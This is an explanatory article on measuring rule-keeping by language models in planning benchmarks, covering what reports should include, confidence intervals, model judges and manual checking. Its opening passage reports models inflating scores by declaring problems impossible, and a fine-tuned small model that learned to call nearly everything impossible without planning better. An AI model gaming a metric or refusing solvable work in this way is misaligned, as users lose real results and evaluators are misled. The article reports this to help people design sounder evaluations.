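With thinking turned off, Qwen3.5-27B scored 30.9% over all 1,000 problems, and more than half of that score came from calling problems impossible. A program that always replied "impossible" would score 25.6%, higher than seven of the 11 set-ups scored. Masud and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-2B on some of the stored answers. Its score on the other problems rose from 2.4% to 27.1% because it had learned to call almost everything impossible. Its share of correct plans rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%.

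A report on how well a model keeps rules should therefore include:

- **All-pass beside average-pass.** In *OpenComputer*, GPT-5.4 passed 88.4% of the checks on an average task but completed only 68.3% of the tasks.
- **Refusals and unreadable answers, each in its own column.** Both should stay in the total, or a model could raise its score by not answering the hard puzzles.
- **The exact model, date, reasoning effort and token limit.** Thinking raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 30.9% to 80.3%.
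- **The tools available**, such as a code environment or a solver.
- **The number of puzzles and the number of runs per puzzle.**

### How many puzzles are enough?

GPT-5.2-pro kept every rule on 65% of the 200 problems set by Tso and colleagues. The standard error, which measures how much such a rate varies by chance, is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 65% rate, from about 58% to 72%.

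This interval treats the 200 problems as a random sample, but the researchers chose 20 from each of ten fields. If we only want to know how the model would do on new problems in the same mix, the interval narrows to about 60–70%, because much of the variation is between fields. Neither interval is much use to a company that only plans delivery routes, because both cover a mix of fields.

The usual standard error formula fails when a model commits no violations in a test, because it gives zero. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of 300 answers without a violation is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1%, this is about 5%, so a model with no violations on 300 puzzles could still have a true rate of about 1%. In general, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 puzzles without a violation.

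The same mistake can occur at the bottom of a ranking. Amazon's Nova Pro planned none of the 533 possible trips in *TREK* perfectly. Qi and colleagues give its 95% interval as 0.0% to 0.0%, but its true success rate could be as high as about 0.6%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, three violations in 1,000 answers give an interval of about 0.1% to 0.9%.

The 300 trials should each use a different puzzle. Ten runs on each of 30 puzzles also make 300 trials, but they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on a new puzzle. Repeated runs are useful for testing whether the model gives a feasible answer to the same puzzle every time.

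### Rules that code cannot test

Some rules are too vague for a program to check. In *U-Define*, users mark each rule as hard or soft. A formal checker tests the hard rules, and a model judge gives each plan one to five stars for the soft ones, such as keeping a relaxed pace. *TripScore* (2025) scores a trip's quality only after the trip has passed checks on format and common sense, so a trip with an impossible connection gets no credit for being pleasant.

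Even a definite requirement can be hard to test in code. Wei and colleagues found 17 tasks with at least one such requirement and left them out of their benchmark. For example, a program may be able to confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but not that the arrow visibly joins the right two boxes.

A model judge can help here, though it makes some mistakes. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro judged 54 plans that people considered valid although they differed from the reference. Its instructions were to test whether each plan met the goal and constraints rather than whether it resembled the reference. It agreed with people on 92.6% of the plans, so it rejected about four valid ones.

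It is often better to make the rule precise. For example, "not too many night shifts" can be tested if it is rewritten as "at most three night shifts a week". The person who needs the roster should choose the number, because otherwise the checker will apply a limit that person didn't set.

### Checking without code

A person can follow the same procedure with paper or a spreadsheet:

1. Number the rules and add the obvious ones.
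2. Copy the plan into a table, ignoring the model's explanation.
3. Tick off every person, task or item to make sure that each appears as often as it should.
4. Take one rule at a time and write down the values it depends on, such as "rule 5: Ana 4, Ben 2, broken".
5. Add up the totals again.
6. If the model repairs the plan, check every rule again, because the repair may have broken another one.

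Sorting the table to suit the rule helps, for example by nurse and then by date to check rest time between shifts. If there are too many rules to test, a spot check may still find a violation, but it can't show that the plan is feasible.
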